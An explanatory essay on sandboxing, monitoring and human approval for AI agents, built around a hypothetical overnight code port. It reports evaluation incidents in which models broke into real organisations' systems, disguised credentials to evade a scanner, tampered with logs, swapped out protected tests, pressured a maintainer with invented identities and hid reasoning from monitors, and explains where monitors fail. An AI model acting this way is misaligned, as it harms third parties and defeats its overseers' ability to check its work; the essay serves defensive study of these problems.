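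The port can begin with no egress, meaning no network traffic leaves the sandbox. Blocking everything by default is safer than blocking known dangers, because nobody can list every address an agent should avoid. Anthropic has set up its own computing clusters this way. The programmer then runs a trial build and sees what fails. Rust has to download libraries, and the agent has to save its work to the company's Git server. She adds the library source and the Git server to an allowlist, the list of destinations a sandbox may contact, and leaves everything else blocked.

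The agent must not be able to switch the block off. Usually the sandbox's only route out is a proxy that checks each requested destination against the list, forwards or refuses the request, and records what it did. Some products only set a variable inside the sandbox that tells programs where to find the proxy. Any program can ignore that variable, so the taxonomy TechRadar describes gives this arrangement 1 out of 4. The block also has to cover every kind of traffic, including the lookups that turn a site's name into a numerical address. Green (2026) mentions in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model in September after an agent used such lookups to contact an outside chatbot.

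The agent also needs a credential for the Git server. The quickest solution is to copy the programmer's own access token into the container, but then the agent, or an attacker who planted instructions in a file it reads, could change every repository that she can. Anthropic's first hosted agents had this weakness. They kept access tokens in the container, so an attacker only had to get Claude to read its own environment.

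A separate credential for each run limits the damage any one run can do. The programmer can issue one that opens a single repository and expires in the morning. If she later finds that a branch was deleted, the server's records show which run deleted it, and she can cancel that run's credential without stopping her other agents. Anthropic considers narrow credentials an obvious precaution but doesn't rely on them, because whoever sets the limits has to guess what a model can't do with one, and models keep getting better.

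Anthropic's Managed Agents service therefore keeps tokens out of the sandbox's reach. For Git, the service uses the token to copy the repository in at the start and sets up the connection, so the agent can fetch and save code without handling the token. For many other tools, the service keeps credentials in a vault, a separate store for secrets. Suppose the agent wants to open a ticket in the company's issue tracker:

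1. The agent calls the tracker tool with the text of the ticket.
2. The call goes to a proxy outside the sandbox, with a token that identifies only the session.
3. The proxy uses that token to fetch the tracker's real credentials from the vault, then sends the request.
4. The proxy returns the tracker's reply. Neither the agent nor the harness ever has the credentials.

A vault prevents the agent from copying or leaking the key, but the agent can still do whatever the key permits. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, describes a gym agent whose permissions specified which endpoint it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI recommends tying each action to a particular user, operation, resource and condition. The tracker's proxy could then accept new tickets for the invoicing project and refuse requests to delete old ones.

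Limits on time, memory, disk space and spending restrict what an agent can do once other safeguards have failed, but they don't contain it. The runs in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems in 2026 each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. An eight-hour limit would have ended each one early, though perhaps not before the break-in.

Each run should have its own machine, files and credentials, so that a mistake in one can't spread to the others. Services shared between runs are harder to separate.

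### What an allowed service can reach

The two entries on the programmer's allowlist both give the agent more access than she may expect. In many companies, saving new code to the Git server triggers a build server to compile and test it. The build server may have open internet access and the keys for releasing software, so the agent's code would run outside the sandbox with more access than the agent has inside it. She can have the build server ignore the agent's branch until she approves it, or run those builds under the same limits as the sandbox.

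Companies often download libraries through a package proxy, which fetches them from the internet and keeps copies. The agent can contact only the proxy, but the proxy can contact the internet, so a flaw in the proxy may give the agent internet access. Green recounts that a package proxy was the only outside connection OpenAI's agents were allowed to use before they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and that the agents found previously unknown flaws in the proxy.

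To find out what a sandbox can reach, an engineer has to follow each entry on the allowlist outward and ask what that service can contact, change or run:

| Allowed service | What the agent needs it for | What else it may put within reach | A narrower arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package proxy | Downloading libraries | The internet, and other agents that use the proxy | A fixed, read-only set of approved libraries |
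| Git server | Saving code | Build servers and their keys, other repositories | One branch, with no automatic builds |
| Team chat | Reporting progress | Colleagues, and any agents that read the channel | Permission to post in one channel |
| Web-page reader | Looking up documentation | Any site that acts on the requests it receives | Saved copies of the pages |

Shared services can also connect runs that engineers meant to keep apart. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green describes agents in separate sandboxes leaving instructions for each other in a shared package cache. The instructions changed the behavior of the agents that found them. Giving agents read-only access to the cache would have closed that channel.

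An agent can learn a lot about its deployment even without access to the outside network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox and asked it to find out how and why it had been deployed. At first the agent could contact only internal proxies for language models. AISI reports that the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the operator's full name, worked out part of the cloud infrastructure and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research. This information does no harm while it stays in the sandbox, but it would help an agent that later found a way out.

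### Anthropic's unsealed evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests for unexpected internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes the review of 141,006 runs. In six of those runs, across three incidents, a Claude model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems.

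All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The prompt described an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the machines connected without either company knowing. By the time of the post, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organizations, neither of which had detected the activity.

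The review also missed a fourth incident, in a run from January, because the AI agent Anthropic used to search for relevant transcripts overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which Anthropic had asked for an independent investigation. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

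| Model | Runs | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this run in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company that shared its fictional target's name, and reached several hundred rows of production data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
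| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

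Mythos 5 nearly stopped early in the run, when it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of model alignment. Claude had been told it was offline, so it could arguably have mistaken real companies for part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic revised that judgment and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

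Anthropic had meanwhile rerun the models from points within the transcripts, changing the evidence they saw. Given clearer signs that it was on the real internet, Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but acted much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same tool results one at a time, without the preceding context, were much more likely to see them as signs of a real system. The research model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its earlier decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

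Anthropic now says the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, continuing to pursue the task even when that could cause harm. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide their actions. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Those models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was, so the rates may not carry over to real systems.

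The September account seems better supported, because it rests on what the models did when the evidence changed as well as on their own explanations. The setup was still at fault, though. Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope.

### AISI's test with the internet on

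Mythos 5 also misbehaved in a test that deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in which seven models attacked simulated networks from inside virtual machines. AISI gave the models internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and contained the incident within about an hour. The institute has found no evidence of harm, but notes that in several cases only the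 vigilance of individual people prevented it.

Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These figures don't allow a clean comparison between models, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort and the runs were not fully separate. Each agent had its own virtual machine, but all of them could read GitHub. One agent left public messages there offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them.

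No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack AISI's systems, so stronger isolation from the host would not have helped any more than it would have in Anthropic's cases. The test also makes it harder to blame Anthropic's incidents entirely on the false statement that Claude was offline, since AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet. But AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real, and it had not told them to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet.

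### Checks before each run

Some of the practices that followed are simple enough to use in the overnight port. In August, Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt a set of these practices, which Anthropic also follows internally.

Someone has to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. By default, it should connect only to the model's API, the service through which a program calls the model. The programmer could run a short script inside her sandbox that tries a few addresses outside the allowlist, and start the agent only if every attempt fails. She would need to repeat the test each night because a network change during the day can reopen a connection.

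Anthropic also wants testers to have the model itself look for weaknesses, first by examining the configuration and then by trying to get out. The model should have instructions to stop and report if it succeeds, and people should supervise it closely, with no internet access and ideally a second sandbox around the first. A brief trial isn't enough if the real evaluation will run thousands of times. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out in any one run:

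Chance of at least one escape in 10 trial runs = 1 − 0.999^10 ≈ 1%

Chance of at least one escape in 1,000 real runs = 1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

Testers should also confirm that the agent can complete the task within its limits. Agents often look for another route when the intended target is offline or the task is impossible. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its scope. Such obstacles don't explain every case, because other agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed. For the port, a trial build would show whether the allowlist is missing a library that the Rust code requires.

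Impossible tasks may also do damage during training. Anthropic has found that training environments where a model can cheat, or can succeed only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments with these or other defects that allowed cheating. In later simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Anthropic's ordinary models did not behave as badly in the same simulations.

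The prompt should state which targets, actions and parts of the network are in scope, and phrase the limits as instructions. Anthropic's example is to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access." The instruction applies even if someone has left a connection open. If an agent is told it has no access and then finds a working connection, it has reason to doubt either the prompt or the connection. The Claude models mostly doubted the connection and treated real companies as part of a simulation.

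### How much a stated limit helps

Anthropic's Siren evaluation directly measures what such instructions achieve by tempting models to leave weakened sandboxes. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, used more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 different sandboxes, from light separation to full virtual machines, each with an easily found flaw. Each ran inside a second sandbox that was cut off from the real internet. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) adds that the agents couldn't finish some tasks without leaving. Some prompts stressed urgency or asked for a thorough search, but none gave permission to leave the sandbox.

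Recent models have low rates of misuse, but these rates include only uses of outside material that no reasonable reading of the task would allow. The same models looked outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

The researchers then added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the system prompt. Among other things, the rules forbade the agent to read the host machine's files, use credentials unrelated to the task or send data to unapproved destinations, and required it to stop and report if it lacked something it needed. Attempts to go outside fell by 68% to 96%, depending on the model. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the recent models still went outside in at most about 2% of scenarios, except Mythos 5, which did so in nearly a quarter.

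Giving the agent a tool to report a weakness to the people who run the sandbox lowered the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points. When a second tool showed whether another model had already reported the problem, the recent models went outside in 1.1% to 10% of scenarios. These tools and the instruction to stop and report may work partly because they give an agent something acceptable to do when it can't finish, though the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of the prohibitions.

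Combining the rules and reporting tools with an automatic check of each command before it ran reduced misuse the most. Misuse fell to zero for five of the six models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026).

However, everyday sandboxes may contain flaws unlike the ones Anthropic chose, and the models often suspected a test. The four recent models, which behaved better, raised that possibility in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. Anthropic can't tell whether suspicion made the recent models more careful or whether the same training produced both the suspicion and the care. It also can't fully explain why they did better, and it warns that none of these measures replaces configuring and patching the sandbox properly.

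### Whether better sandboxes would be enough

The chief executive of Coder, writing in TechRadar, calls the idea of AI escape a "red herring". He argues that many sandboxes lack basic protections, such as network access controls and separate privileges, and that the OpenAI incident would have gone very differently in a properly configured one. His company has a commercial interest in sandboxing, but much of what happened in 2026 supports him. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Axios added a correction to *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) noting that, by Anthropic's account, the models did not "escape".

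OpenAI's case fits his argument less well. Its agents had a single permitted connection and found flaws in it that were unknown at the time. A more restricted proxy might have limited what they could do next, but nobody can patch an undiscovered flaw. Kaviani expects models to keep finding such flaws even as companies strengthen their systems, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). Anthropic's engineers write that more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding routes around limits that nobody thought to write down.

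Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, describes a danger that exists even if no sandbox fails. In the package cache, one agent's instructions changed another agent's behaviour. Green calls this one half of a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The other half is an agent that passes the instructions on. He argues that all the parts of a worm would be in place if personal agents replaced the training runs and email, Slack or shared documents replaced the cache. OpenAI has released evidence that models will pass on self-copying instructions, although Green notes that nobody has yet seen such an attack in the wild.

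How much a better sandbox can help therefore depends on the job. Most of the risk in the overnight port comes from connections the agent doesn't need, and the programmer can close them. Anthropic still describes secure infrastructure as only one of several layers and wants Claude to behave well when the others fail. Claude's behavior matters more when the agent answers its owner's email. She can't block the mail server without ending the job, so she has to limit whom the agent may write to and what it may send. Some of the messages it reads will also come from strangers.

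## Monitoring the whole run instead of single actions

An allowlist can limit an email agent to one mail server, but it can't stop the agent from sending harmful messages through that server. A person or another program has to judge what the agent does with that access. The simplest way is to check each action before it runs, which works well for short tasks but less well as sessions get longer.

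### How acceptable actions add up to an unacceptable result

A typical checker blocks actions that a rule forbids, prompts the user about sensitive ones, and lets the rest run.

Suppose the programmer has made the tests folder read-only, and six tests in the overnight port still fail at 2 a.m. The agent copies the tests to a new folder and edits six of the copies. An hour later, it changes the project's settings so that the test command uses the new folder, and every test passes. The agent has replaced the tests that she told it not to touch, but a checker that judges each step alone has no reason to flag any of them, because programmers copy files, edit tests and change settings every day.

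In July 2026 OpenAI described a more serious case involving its long-running model. While working on a problem, the model found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions, and it tried to recover them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it contained a credential. The model then disguised the credential, and wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner. A monitor that reads the reasoning as well as the commands can use that admission, unlike a scanner that only searches commands for credentials.

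Checking actions separately also gives a persistent agent many chances. Suppose a checker stops 95% of attempts to do something forbidden, and the agent tries 20 different ways:

Chance that at least one gets through = 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

This assumes the attempts are independent. The checker judges the twentieth attempt as if it were the first, but anyone reading the whole session would see a series of refusals and become suspicious.

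Single-action checks are still useful against actions that are dangerous on their own. In the "auto-review" mode of OpenAI's Codex, a second model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, then blocks the risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary experiments on runs from the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

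### What a trajectory monitor reads and does

A trajectory monitor is usually another language model. It receives the record of the session so far and a question, such as whether the agent is getting around one of the user's restrictions. Anthropic asks outside testers to run a monitor continuously over the model's thinking, actions and network activity, and to tell the monitor what is in scope. The monitor can be a model or a set of fixed rules.

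| What the monitor reads | What it can show | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and scope | Whether anyone authorized an action | A summary may have dropped a restriction |
| The model's written reasoning | Why the agent chose an action | The model may write very little or leave out what matters |
| Actions | What the agent tried to do | A mistake and deliberate sabotage can look the same |
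| Results | What happened, and what the agent knew before its next step | Programs in the background may report nothing |
| Network traffic | Connections that the session log doesn't mention | The destination may be visible but not the content |

The agent must not be able to change these records. OpenAI found that the models involved in the Hugging Face incident had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from automatic graders. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

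The monitor compares the record with what the user asked for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a scale from 0 to 4 for this comparison. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Level 4 covers actions that seem to be part of a broader misaligned plan. When OpenAI published the card, its monitor had assigned level 4 only in false alarms and artificial tests of the monitor.

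In one simulated level 3 example, a user asked Astra to set up a persistent helper agent that would fix failing code checks every hour and merge the repairs. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off the requirement to approve each action. A user could legitimately ask for those settings, so the monitor needs the original request to detect that this user had not.

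The monitor also has a limited context window, and an overnight session may not fit in it. The monitor may have to read the session in parts or work from summaries, so the harness should give it the user's restrictions word for word, just as it should give them to the agent.

When a monitor finds a problem, it can respond in four ways:

- It can log the problem for later review. A false alarm then costs almost nothing, but the agent keeps going.
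- It can alert a person, who may be asleep.
- It can pause the session. The work survives, but a false alarm at 1 a.m. may waste the rest of the night.
- It can block the action. If the session then continues, the agent may look for another way, so the monitor needs to take the blocked attempt into account when it judges what follows.

### OpenAI's rebuilt monitor

OpenAI paused its long-running model after incidents such as the GitHub pull request and rebuilt its safeguards. A new monitor reviews the run's actions as they happen and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect the actions in a long session and see when the monitor had intervened.

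OpenAI tested the new system by rerunning the model, with the safeguards on, in a small set of internal environments where it had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

Besides the nested Codex session and the command to kill every process, the monitor missed a case in which the model found that a resource had disappeared and began exploring the same user's other machines. The model also tried, without a good reason, to enter other employees' machines, but failed.

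Those cases were low in severity partly because the kill command timed out before it ran and the model couldn't get into the colleagues' machines. Someone relying on the monitor alone could not have counted on either.

OpenAI also doesn't give the number of test cases, the detection rate or the false-alarm rate, and all the environments came from failures it already knew about. A model may behave differently on a second run, partly because OpenAI could not reconstruct the environments perfectly, so some runs may not have contained the original misbehaviour. The replay makes it likely that the new system is better than the old one, but it doesn't show how often the new one would catch an unfamiliar problem. OpenAI reported seeing no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access.

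By October, OpenAI had a monitoring system with several layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. Activation probes are small detectors that look for patterns in the model's internal activity, so they don't depend on what it writes. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the reviewer models examine reasoning and tool use. Investigative agents can then read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in.

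### How soon the monitor acts

A monitor can judge an action before it runs, later in the session, or after the session ends. Suppose the overnight port takes 1,200 actions between 6 p.m. and 4 a.m., or one every 30 seconds. If a person starts looking 18 minutes after something goes wrong, the agent has taken 36 more actions. After 30 minutes, it has taken 60. If the person doesn't look until 8 a.m., the agent has already finished.

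#### Review after the fact

Reviewing finished transcripts is the easiest kind of monitoring to arrange, since the monitor can take as long as it needs without slowing the agent down. It also lets a company search old sessions for a problem it has only just recognised. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automatic reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards, so even a harmful run could go without one. Anthropic has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most of its other internal use of agents built on its most advanced models. Reviewing a run afterwards can limit later damage, but it can't undo a message that an agent has already sent, such as the false police tip in Philadelphia.

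#### Alerts during the run

Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI monitored internal coding agents and long-running sessions but paid less attention to research work such as training and evaluations, where the incident took place. It has since set a goal of monitoring every workload in which a model is connected to tools. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour.

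OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through the expanded system. Business Today reports that in this replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI already knew about the incident when it built the system, and the incident may have influenced the design.

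In September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration mistake. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. This live incident is better evidence than the replay, although it is one case and the model was already online when the alert arrived.

#### Blocking before the action

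Anthropic has built a new classifier for internal evaluations to detect when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has not published figures for how many attempts it catches or how many harmless tasks it ends.

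Ending the task makes sense in an evaluation, where the company can run the test again. It would be a drastic response to one suspicious command in the overnight port, where the programmer might prefer a pause. Blocking also requires the harness to wait for a verdict on each action. If each check took two seconds, checking 1,200 actions would add 40 minutes to the run. A harness could reduce this delay by checking only actions with effects outside the sandbox, but it would then miss the slow replacement of the tests.

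Penalizing a model during training whenever a monitor catches it may teach it to avoid getting caught instead of behaving well. Anthropic therefore modified the classifier for its training environments to avoid creating this incentive. Separately, Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in a fraction of its runs. It tries to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasons, and it has since added technical measures to reduce that risk.

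### Why false alarms matter so much

A small error rate becomes a large one when a checker makes 1,200 decisions in a night. As an illustration, suppose it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions and each flag pauses the session:

Chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 70%

About 70% of harmless sessions would stop at least once. To lower that to 5%, the checker could wrongly flag only about one action in 23,000.

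The calculation assumes independent errors. But a checker might repeatedly flag one harmless habit, such as reading a file that contains a password. The false alarms would then cluster in the sessions where agents do this, interrupting fewer sessions but stopping each of them repeatedly. A trajectory monitor that gives one verdict per session avoids accumulating errors across actions, but it can't stop the agent mid-session. If it gives a new verdict after every action, it again has 1,200 chances to be wrong, although its errors will be far from independent because it keeps rereading much of the same text.

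False alarms also overwhelm the people who review them when real problems are rare. For a second illustration, suppose one session in 10,000 is bad, and the monitor flags 90% of bad sessions and 1% of harmless ones. In a million sessions:

Bad sessions flagged = 100 × 0.90 = 90

Harmless sessions flagged = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Share of alerts that are real = 90 / 10,089 ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one alert in 100 flags a bad session, even though the monitor catches nine out of ten bad sessions. At five minutes per alert, reviewers would spend about 840 hours checking alerts. After dismissing a hundred harmless alerts, a reviewer may well dismiss the next one too quickly.

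This arithmetic is a good reason to use several layers. Suppose a slower, more careful monitor rereads everything that the first one flags, and passes on 95% of the bad sessions but only 2% of the harmless ones. People would then receive about 285 alerts, roughly 30% of them real, and could review them in about 24 hours. The second monitor would miss four or five of the 90 bad sessions. The gain would be smaller if both monitors tended to make the same mistakes, which is likely if they use the same model.

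In OpenAI's figures, the number of alerts depends heavily on the threshold. In the simulation that produced the hourly helper, Astra worked on 54,218 tasks based on past internal use of Codex. According to OpenAI, 34 tasks (0.063%) received flags at level 3 or above, while 13.62% received flags at level 1 or 2. If people reviewed every flag, they would see about 7,400 minor cases along with the 34 serious ones. Each simulated task covered only the agent's last turn in a conversation, so the rates for a ten-hour session could be quite different.

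Reviewers can also wrongly dismiss alerts. Anthropic found that people had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use longer. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its rebuilt monitor cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt less often. The company says it has done this without weakening the safeguards, but a higher threshold usually misses more real cases unless the monitor also improves.

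### When the written reasoning stops helping

Many monitors rely heavily on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Actions alone often don't show intent. If an agent leaves a rounding bug in the Rust code, the bug may be accidental or deliberate, and only the reasoning is likely to show which. In March 2026 OpenAI was optimistic that this evidence would remain useful. Its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* argued that models that can't easily change how they reason in writing are also less likely to be able to hide their reasoning from a monitor.

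Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

#### What OpenAI measured

In one set of tests, models had to follow a rule about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. The system card also reports an estimate by AISI that Astra could solve competition maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes without writing any reasoning, up from 3.6 minutes for Sol. Astra may have seen some of the problems during training, so that estimate could be too high.

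OpenAI then compared three kinds of monitor. One reads only the model's reasoning, another reads only its actions and their results, and the third reads everything. The score combines the share of real cases a monitor catches with the share of harmless cases it clears, so a monitor can't score well by flagging everything.

The reasoning-only monitor scored lower with Astra than with Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less reasoning and sometimes none. The gap narrowed when Astra reasoned at greater length. The monitor that read everything also generally scored lower with Astra. The action-only monitor scored higher, but part of that gain isn't reassuring. In one test, both models secretly passed on confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid them more clumsily.

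These tests did not push the model to avoid detection. OpenAI ran others that did:

| What the model did | Reasoning-only monitor | Monitor that also read the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged company services on instruction, while hiding it | Astra evaded it much more often than Sol | A specialized monitor caught nearly every case; OpenAI's production system sometimes gave cases too low a priority to page the security team |
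| Attacked a decoy server on instruction | Caught every case when the model didn't know about the monitor, but far fewer when it did | Caught every case |
| Deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, while hiding it | Caught under 11% of Astra's cases and nearly all of Sol's | The first layer of the production system caught almost none, for either model |

In the decoy test, Astra wrote much less reasoning once it knew that a monitor was reading it, although nobody had told Astra to hide anything. In some successful attacks, it wrote no reasoning. Knowing about the monitor made no clear difference in the dangerous-knowledge test, where the monitor caught far fewer cases only after OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection.

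Reading a model's actions helps most when the actions themselves are evidence of wrongdoing. An attack on a server leaves a record of commands, but a wrong answer on a test looks the same whether or not the model knew the right one. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

#### How much this weakens monitoring

OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text. In another test, it asked Astra to secretly solve maths problems during a coding job. The problems needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and a monitor that read everything detected the extra work every time. OpenAI therefore thinks evasion may be largely limited to tasks the model can do without written reasoning.

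*Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical review of the system card, disputes this. An agent can reason in writing about the innocent parts of a plan and leave out the part that would give it away. The maths test was also unusually easy for the monitor, which was told to look for irrelevant maths. The critic is probably right that the limit is looser than OpenAI suggests, though nobody has shown how much looser.

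OpenAI's main reassurance is that most of the evasion happened on instruction and that Astra misbehaves less often than Sol. In the Codex simulation, Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. But those counts came from the same kind of monitoring, so if Astra's misbehaviour is harder to detect, missed cases could explain some of the difference.

The cause of the decline affects whether OpenAI can reverse it. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalize what Astra wrote in its reasoning, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture don't explain its greater control. It found that this control rose along with the ability to work without written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline is too large for general improvement alone to explain.

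Much of the public argument was about Astra's "looped" layers, which process the same text repeatedly before the model writes its next word. This allows the model to do more reasoning that it doesn't write down. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the method further. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping written reasoning readable.

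On 10 November OpenAI published a broader study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which found that models do more without written reasoning when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors, which is another reason for caution about those measures.

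GPT-6.2 Astra continued the trend later that month. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. Monitors that also read the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. thezvi expects that reasoning monitors will soon have little value where they matter most, and sees no plan to fix this. OpenAI is adding evidence from other sources, such as the activation probes in its October system, but has said it is uncertain whether such efforts will preserve its confidence in monitoring.

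Companies could also choose models that are easier to monitor. According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a smaller model with long written reasoning can sometimes match a larger one with short reasoning. The smaller model is easier to oversee but needs more computing power, so a company that handles millions of requests would spend more money and time using it.

Customers have less information than OpenAI does. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's public service provided reasoning summaries inconsistently, and up to 80% were missing in long simulated cyber sessions. If the programmer sets up a monitor for the overnight port, she should base it on the commands, their results and the proxy's record of network traffic, and use the reasoning as extra evidence when it is available. That monitor could detect the agent switching to its own copy of the tests. It probably couldn't establish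 whether a bug in the Rust code was deliberate, but the original tests would catch the bug either way if they cover that part of the program.

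## Human approval, interruption and shutdown

If the programmer approved every action in the overnight port herself instead of relying on a monitor, she would have to stay up until 4 a.m. and answer about 1,200 prompts. Long before the end, she would probably be clicking "approve" without reading. It makes more sense to ask her only about the few decisions that need her attention, and to give her a dependable way to stop the session.

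### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before it starts work. Some wanted a different plan, but they must have read the one they rejected.

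Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

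Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started without the prompts.

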